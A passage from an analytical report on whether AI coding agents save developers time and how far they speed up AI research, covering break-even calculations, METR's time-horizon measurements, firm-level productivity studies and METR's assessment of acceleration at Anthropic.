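The earlier calculation of when an agent saves time put all the developer's effort into one figure and assumed that a successful attempt needed no repair. The following illustration, with invented numbers, relaxes both assumptions. Let

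- *T* be the time the task takes by hand;
- *h* the time spent prompting the agent and waiting for it;
- *r* the time spent reviewing the result;
- *c* the time spent cleaning up a usable attempt;
- *p* the chance that an attempt is usable.

The developer always spends *h* + *r*. If the attempt is usable, they spend *c* more. Otherwise they throw it away and do the task by hand, so the expected time with AI is

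*h* + *r* + *pc* + (1 − *p*)*T*

This is less than *T* only if

*p*(*T* − *c*) > *h* + *r*

The left side is the average amount of work AI saves, and the right side is the time spent trying to use it. Suppose prompting and waiting take 15 minutes and review takes 20.

| Task | Time by hand (*T*) | Clean-up (*c*) | Chance of a usable attempt needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour task, light clean-up | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | Over 39% |
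| Two-hour task, heavy clean-up | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | Over 58% |
| The same kind of task for an expert | 45 minutes | 20 minutes | No chance is high enough |

The expert wouldn't save time even if the agent always produced something usable, because prompting, waiting, review and clean-up would take 55 minutes and the expert can do the task by hand in 45.

The next table shows the time ratio as the agent improves while the other costs stay the same.

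| Chance of a usable attempt | Two-hour task, light clean-up | Two-hour task, heavy clean-up | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.33 |

If its output needs heavy clean-up, a model could improve its score from 20% to 58% without saving any time. For the expert, it could gain 60 points and still make the work take a third longer. A developer who avoids AI until it saves time would notice none of this progress, then start saving time as soon as the model passed the break-even score.

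The time saved can also grow quickly, because a better model may shorten the other steps too. Suppose a later model still succeeds 80% of the time, but its code is clearer and it needs less instruction, so prompting and waiting take 5 minutes in total, review takes 5 and clean-up takes 5. The expert's expected time falls from 60 minutes to 23, and the time ratio falls from 1.33 to 0.51. Both models would get the same score on a benchmark that records only successes.

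METR's August 2025 study of 18 issues from the trial's projects gives rough real values for some of these quantities: 78 minutes to complete an issue by hand, a 38% pass rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, by METR's estimate, 26 minutes to clean up changes that passed. With those figures, AI saves time only if prompting, waiting and review take a total of less than about 20 minutes. If they took the 35 minutes assumed above, the time ratio would be about 1.2, close to the trial's 1.19. The match is a coincidence because the 35 minutes are invented and the trial's developers often worked alongside the AI instead of handing it a whole issue.

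The same study contains an estimate that favours AI. METR estimated that the 15 changes it reviewed, including those that failed the tests, would take an average of 42 minutes each to make mergeable. A developer who could repair every attempt in that time would save time as long as prompting, waiting and review took less than 36 minutes. But METR's reviewers made their estimates by comparing each change with the finished human version, which a developer fixing an open issue wouldn't have. METR calls the estimates very rough.

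The illustration leaves out other complications. The developer may learn something about the problem from a failed attempt, or be misled by it. Waiting wastes little time if the developer has other work to do. The developer must also be able to recognise a usable attempt, which is not always easy, judging by Anthony's remark about people prompting for too long.

### Whose hour a one-hour horizon is

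Time horizons seem to offer a direct comparison with the trial because they measure AI in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on 170 mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *H* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, *H* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is 50% when *t* equals *H*.

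Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about that long. METR saw a conflict between this and the slowdown in the trial, where developers often used this model and many tasks took about an hour. But a 50% chance of success does not necessarily save time. METR warns that a model's time horizon does not mean people can delegate every shorter task to it. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

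The trial's issues also averaged two hours. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 55 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of about 20 minutes. Those two points determine *β*, and the resulting curve gives a 26% chance of success on a two-hour task. In the illustration with light clean-up, a model with this roughly one-hour horizon would make such tasks take about 10% longer.

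The prediction gets worse for AI if the person is an expert in the code, because a one-hour horizon is mostly based on how long contractors take. METR's contractors were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to the particular task. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers' and contractors' times on five recent issues from one of METR's repositories. They report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

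The published times support that range, but there are only four pairs. Maintainers fixed three of the issues in 5 minutes each, while contractors took 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before merging. This issue took the maintainer longest but had the smallest ratio. If contractors spend most of the extra time learning the code, the ratio should shrink on longer tasks, and multiplying a maintainer's two hours by 18 would probably overstate a contractor's time.

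The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took maintainers less than five minutes, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the models and contractors had difficulty for different reasons. Contractors often lacked knowledge of the project's tools, while the models had that knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

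Whether AI saves time therefore depends largely on who would otherwise do the work. For the issue that took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, suppose prompting, waiting and review took 10 minutes and clean-up took 5. An agent would then save the contractor time with any success rate above 9%, while the maintainer would need a rate above 67%. Contractors are also slower at checking work, and took 8 minutes to score a submission in this experiment, against 3.5 for maintainers. But even if all these steps took the contractor twice as long, the threshold would rise only to 19%.

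If two hours of a maintainer's work corresponds to ten hours of a contractor's, the curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a 4% chance of completing such a task. But METR's results on 18 issues from the trial's projects don't fit this conversion. The issues took maintainers 78 minutes on average, and the model passed the tests on 38% of them. The curve predicts the same rate if contractors would take equally long. The sample was small, and METR chose issues with good tests, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that expertise matters less for getting the main function to work than for meeting a project's other requirements, which the same changes failed to satisfy.

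Witkin considers the horizons worthless because the contractors' times are so unreliable. METR paid contractors by the hour, recruited them mainly through its staff's network, and had about three successful attempts per task. On short tasks, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. In Witkin's example, a model with a five-hour horizon might be doing work that takes the right engineer one hour.

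That argument is a good reason not to treat a horizon as an expert's working time, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and included the uncertainty in human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. Witkin replies to arguments of this kind that experts might speed up long tasks much more than short ones, which would flatten the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for a related bias, which would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people.

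For comparison with the trial, though, how well agents perform now matters more than how fast they are improving. A developer deciding whether to try an agent today needs to know how likely it is to succeed on their own task, and can't work that out from a doubling time, even a reliable one.

### Agents in late 2026

Time horizons have grown much longer since the trial. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. A few months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The intervals were wide because the tasks had become almost too easy to measure what the models could do.

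METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 40 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon.

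Increasing an AI's time horizon by the same multiple doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones became steadily harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this measure, the advances after the trial represent more improvement than increases by a similar multiple a few years earlier.

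If the success curve had the same slope as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 40-hour horizon would raise the chance of success on the earlier ten-hour task from 4% to 87%. For a maintainer who needs two hours to do the task by hand, and assuming the same light clean-up as in the illustration, the time ratio would fall from 1.26 to 0.64. Savings could therefore appear within two years of a slowdown, and both measurements could still be correct.

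However, evidence from companies' own work suggests that the curve is too optimistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's research. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). With a 40-hour horizon and the same slope, the curve would predict 97% success on a three-hour task.

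Naam compares time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, but Naam derived the longer horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, not from direct measurements by METR. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff need, the staff's familiarity with the code could also explain much of the difference. Dividing OpenAI's ratio of 33 by METR's ratios of 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times.

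OpenAI's results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Suppose each task would take three hours by hand, with the same 35 minutes of prompting, waiting and review and 30 minutes of clean-up.

| Work at OpenAI | Success rate | Time ratio at the assumed costs |
|---|---|---|
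| Checks on training runs | 79% | 0.54 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 0.81 |
| Complex inference coding | 25% | 0.99 |

A single company could thus cut the time for one job nearly in half and gain almost nothing on another, with the same agents.

METR found an even sharper contrast on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from fixing a bug, but maintainers make similar decisions, such as whether a feature belongs in a project.

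### A test that would separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by giving the same developers both issues from projects they know well and clearly described tasks in unfamiliar code. The AI tools would stay the same, and researchers would randomly allow or forbid them on each task. A task would count as finished only when its code was fit to merge.

| Explanation | Familiar project | Unfamiliar code, clear description |
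|---|---|---|
| The trial understated AI | Speedup, once developers have practice and a good set-up | Speedup |
| Benchmarks overstate AI | Slowdown or no effect | Little or no speedup |
| Each is right about different tasks | Slowdown | Speedup |

None of the trials described so far made this comparison, so the evidence for each explanation comes from studies with different people and tools.

The view that the trial understated AI has the least support. Developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience may have avoided the slowdown, but there were only two. The late-2025 estimates pointed towards a speedup, which fits this view. But the tools had improved by then, so those estimates can't show that the earlier tools were already good enough. A fair test would need well-practised developers using the tools of early 2025.

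There is much stronger evidence that benchmarks overstated what agents could do. Maintainers who reviewed changes for METR rejected about half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes were for SWE-bench Verified's own issues, so a difference in tasks cannot explain that result. Overstated scores can't account for the slowdown by themselves, though. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, freelancers with a much weaker tool than METR's developers had took less than half as long as those without it. If the slowdown happened only because AI was less capable than its scores suggested, the weaker tool should not have helped the freelancers so much.

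The "different tasks" explanation predicts that contrast, and METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors shows how it could arise. The larger slowdown on familiar issues within the trial also supports this explanation. The best account of early 2025 combines the last two explanations: benchmark scores overstated how much finished code agents produced, and the developers in the trial were unusually hard to help. The second trial fits the second point less well, because its new recruits appeared to gain less than the returning developers. Those estimates are too weak to refute the explanation, but it has not yet passed a direct test.

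## From faster coding to more software and faster research

The fourth premise is that a developer who works faster with AI produces much more of value, and the fifth is that a company full of such developers releases much more software. Neither is necessarily true, and timing single tasks can't test either one.

### Speed gains and value gains

AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand and isn't very important to the project, so without AI the researcher might never have built it.

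Suppose the dashboard takes 20 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI, and is worth as much as 2 hours of the researcher's main work, which AI doesn't speed up. In a 40-hour week, the researcher builds the dashboard and spends the other 39 hours on the main work. METR notes that there are two ways to calculate the gain in speed, and here they give different answers:

- The work the researcher would have done without AI still takes 40 hours, so the gain is zero.
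- The work the researcher actually did would have taken 39 + 20 = 59 hours without AI, so they worked 1.48 times as fast.

The value of the week's work rose from 40 to 41, a factor of 1.03. With five such tasks a week, the second method would give 3.4 times the speed, but the work would be worth only 1.13 times as much.

If people choose their tasks sensibly, a task they take on only because of AI is worth more than the time it takes with AI but less than the time it would take by hand. The first method ignores such tasks, so it understates the gain. The second overstates it by counting them at the full time they would take by hand. METR guesses that Anthropic's employees use the second method when they answer surveys. Counting tasks this way may also help explain why respondents to METR's own survey reported larger gains in speed than in value.

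METR's developer trials probably fall between the two methods. Participants knew they would be allowed to use AI on about half of the tasks they listed, so they may have included some they would have skipped without it.

The value gain can also be larger than the speed gain. AI may let someone do valuable work that they couldn't have done without it, and comparing completion times doesn't measure that benefit.

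### More code at 718 firms, but little more output

The best evidence on the fifth premise for ordinary companies comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and progress on planned work, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

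Nobody randomly assigned firms to adopt AI. Chen and Stratton instead compared firms that adopted it at different times:

effect = change at firms that adopted − change over the same period at firms that had not

This removes the effect of anything that affected all the firms equally, such as a general slump in hiring. The comparison is valid only if the two sets of firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a well-run firm might both approve tools quickly and improve faster for other reasons.

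| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Planned work completed | Small increase, could be zero | Small increase, could be zero |

Only the increase in commits was statistically significant for assistants, while all three increases in coding were significant for agents. These effects are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, so the effect on users was probably larger.

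Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting resolved issues and finished "epics". Teams close an issue once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Their estimates for agents rule out an increase in completed work of more than 12%, about half the increase in pull requests. If AI led teams to take on bigger issues, the count would miss some of the gain. To check for this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

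Code review explains much of the gap for agents. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

Review can offset the gain from faster coding. Suppose each change takes 8 hours to write and 2 to review, and AI halves the writing time. If engineers can switch freely between writing and reviewing, a change now takes 6 hours of work instead of 10, and the team produces 1.67 times as many. If each review also takes an hour longer, the team produces only 1.43 times as many. But if only a few senior engineers can review, and they were already fully busy, the longer reviews would cut the number of finished changes by a third, no matter how fast the others write.

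Firms could also have used the gain to employ fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering staff, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. A firm that kept its output constant with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%. The data also end in March 2026, so they show little about how firms may reorganise after several years of using agents.

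### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers, rather than firms, between 2022 and 2026. They combined the developers' public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the randomized trials in which Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests.

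This study was not randomized either. People may adopt a coding agent just as they start an ambitious project, which would itself increase their activity. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and was also active on the matching date. The matches came from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. The researchers also ran the analysis on adoption of coding tools without AI, to check that the method didn't produce effects by itself. These steps reduce the bias, but they can't account for what a developer was planning to do next.

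The next table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 may come from what the measures count. A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use, and it can contain any number of changes. Developers who put more into each release would therefore have produced more software than the 30% increase suggests.

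Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code or changes coming from one stage and the human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. If the two inputs mattered equally initially, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that doubling the code alone raises a stage's output by 21%, and that even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Several stages in a row would shrink the gain further.

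Released software isn't necessarily useful, so the researchers also examined four marketplaces. New apps increased sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Either explanation fits the data, which exclude software that companies write for themselves.

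MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* suggests that better AI will ease these bottlenecks. The researchers' results offer some support, since releases rose by 10% with autocomplete alone and by 30% with all three generations of tools. But the gap between writing code and releasing it remained very large.

### What eight times as much code implies

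AI companies are unusual because their product is AI. Anthropic's merged code per contributor has risen eightfold since 2021–2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

In a note of July 2026, Kwa tried to work out how much more research those contributors were doing. The note treats research as a product of coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results:

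*Y* = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

*Y* is a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *a* at one half, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked. If other work stays the same and the amount of code increases 8-fold, output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on coding's share of the job. By the same formula, output would rise by a factor of 1.9 if that share had been 30% and by a factor of 4.3 if it had been 70%.

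Kwa found that the result depends much less on how well code can replace other work, because researchers can change how they spend their time. When coding and other work are poor substitutes, faster coding soon leaves researchers short of ideas and experiments, so they should spend less time coding. They could produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When the two are good substitutes, researchers should move nearly all their time into coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code. Kwa's equations give the following results for three elasticities of substitution.

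| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed of coding needed, as a multiple | Share of time spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 times |

The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Kwa acknowledges that convenience, company policy or enjoyment may lead them to write more code than would be best for their research. In METR's first trial, developers kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down, which makes this more plausible.

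An elasticity as low as Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Coding would have to be about 270 times as fast, and researchers would spend less than 2% of their time on it. Their estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's figure, because it applies to stages of software production rather than to a researcher's week. But if code is nearly useless without more of the other work, much of the eightfold increase was probably code that added little.

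### How much of the code is real

Kwa estimated how much wordier AI code is from data on ten developers in METR's first trial. Their finished pull requests had 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa calls the 1.83 figure "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 to adjust for wordiness leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that is 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so the later growth can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordy AI code. This is a good argument, but as Kwa also points out, code may become more bloated than before when people produce it too fast to read it.

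Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter, like the dashboard. Kwa reports that METR's own staff write a lot of code they would never have written by hand. That code must still be worth the time it takes to write with AI. If AI makes people less than 25 times as fast at such work, that time is more than 2.4 minutes for code that would take an hour by hand. AI may also speed up the writing of unimportant code more than that of the code an experiment depends on, so that the average line is worth less than it used to be.

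Nate Rush, who helped lead METR's developer trial, objected to an earlier draft on these grounds. In comments included in Kwa's note, Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remains might have very little value. The increase in real code would then be closer to 2.5 times, and the increase in output 1.6 times. Rush also questions who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's average covers anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so it can shift as different kinds of staff start or stop coding. Overall, Rush thinks Kwa changed their mind too much based on a single measure.

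Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' output, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. The formula leaves out any help AI gives with planning, writing or analysis, and including it would raise the estimate. But Rush's corrections are modest, and two of them together would bring the estimate below 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and by having people or models check what share of a sample of the code serves a purpose.

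### From one researcher to the pace of research

Doubling every researcher's output does not double the pace of AI research, because researchers also need computing power (compute) to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

If compute stays the same, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require multiplying their output by 3.5. The table shows the resulting research speed for each of the earlier estimates.

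| Assumption about Anthropic's code | Increase in real code | Researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's example | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Under these formulas, an eightfold increase in code therefore makes research only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and that range does not include uncertainty about the formulas. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured them at Anthropic.

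These figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its overall acceleration was well short of a lasting doubling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It examined the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

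METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates of how much faster the index has grown since October 2025:

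| Analysis | Growth, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only public models, the data could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models that METR saw make that interpretation harder to defend. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent growth look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the opposite worry, that Anthropic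 may optimise more for its own internal benchmarks.

Readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate of 1.9 times is therefore only partly documented in public, though METR judges that the rest of the evidence supports roughly the same conclusion.

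The missing details matter most for bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. At the 718 firms, code review was an obstacle. An AI company may differ because it can test many changes automatically, by training a model and measuring the result, but the published evidence doesn't show whether this explains the difference.

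### What a developer trial cannot measure

A trial like METR's first one measures how long a person takes on a chosen task. Growth in a company's index reflects everything between that task and a better model, including tasks nobody would attempt by hand, work that agents do overnight, time lost in review, and delays while experiments wait for computing power. Measuring this growth doesn't require anyone to work without AI, so refusals to do so can't distort the result. It also doesn't require converting speed into value, because the purpose of the research is to produce better models.

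METR had no control group. It compared one company with its own past, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The pace could also have risen for many reasons, and there was no random assignment to isolate the effect of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

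The index is also made of benchmarks, so training aimed at tasks that a program can grade could raise the index faster than it raises the models' usefulness in other work. Models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure. METR limits its conclusion to clearly specified tasks for this reason.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

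Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much more productive researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods are improving faster, their pace must more than double for the overall pace to double. Cotra estimates that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally, this range implies that researchers are 4 to 9 times as productive.

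Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but this is weak support for Cotra's estimate because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own gains.

The same calculation applies to Kwa's estimate. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times implies that better methods supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. If methods improve 1.8 times as fast and training compute grows as before, models improve about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This is below METR's central estimate but within its range. Kwa's figure covers only coding in the second quarter of 2026, so newer models and AI's help with other work could account for some of the difference.

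More compute for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both researchers' output and their compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling output alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli calculates that, after accounting for the added compute, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. This calculation relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy compute, not on published figures for how much it had. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through.

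AI's share matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company must judge whether progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

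Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is under half, AI alone would have made it less than 1.5 times as fast. The public evidence is too imprecise to choose between these estimates.
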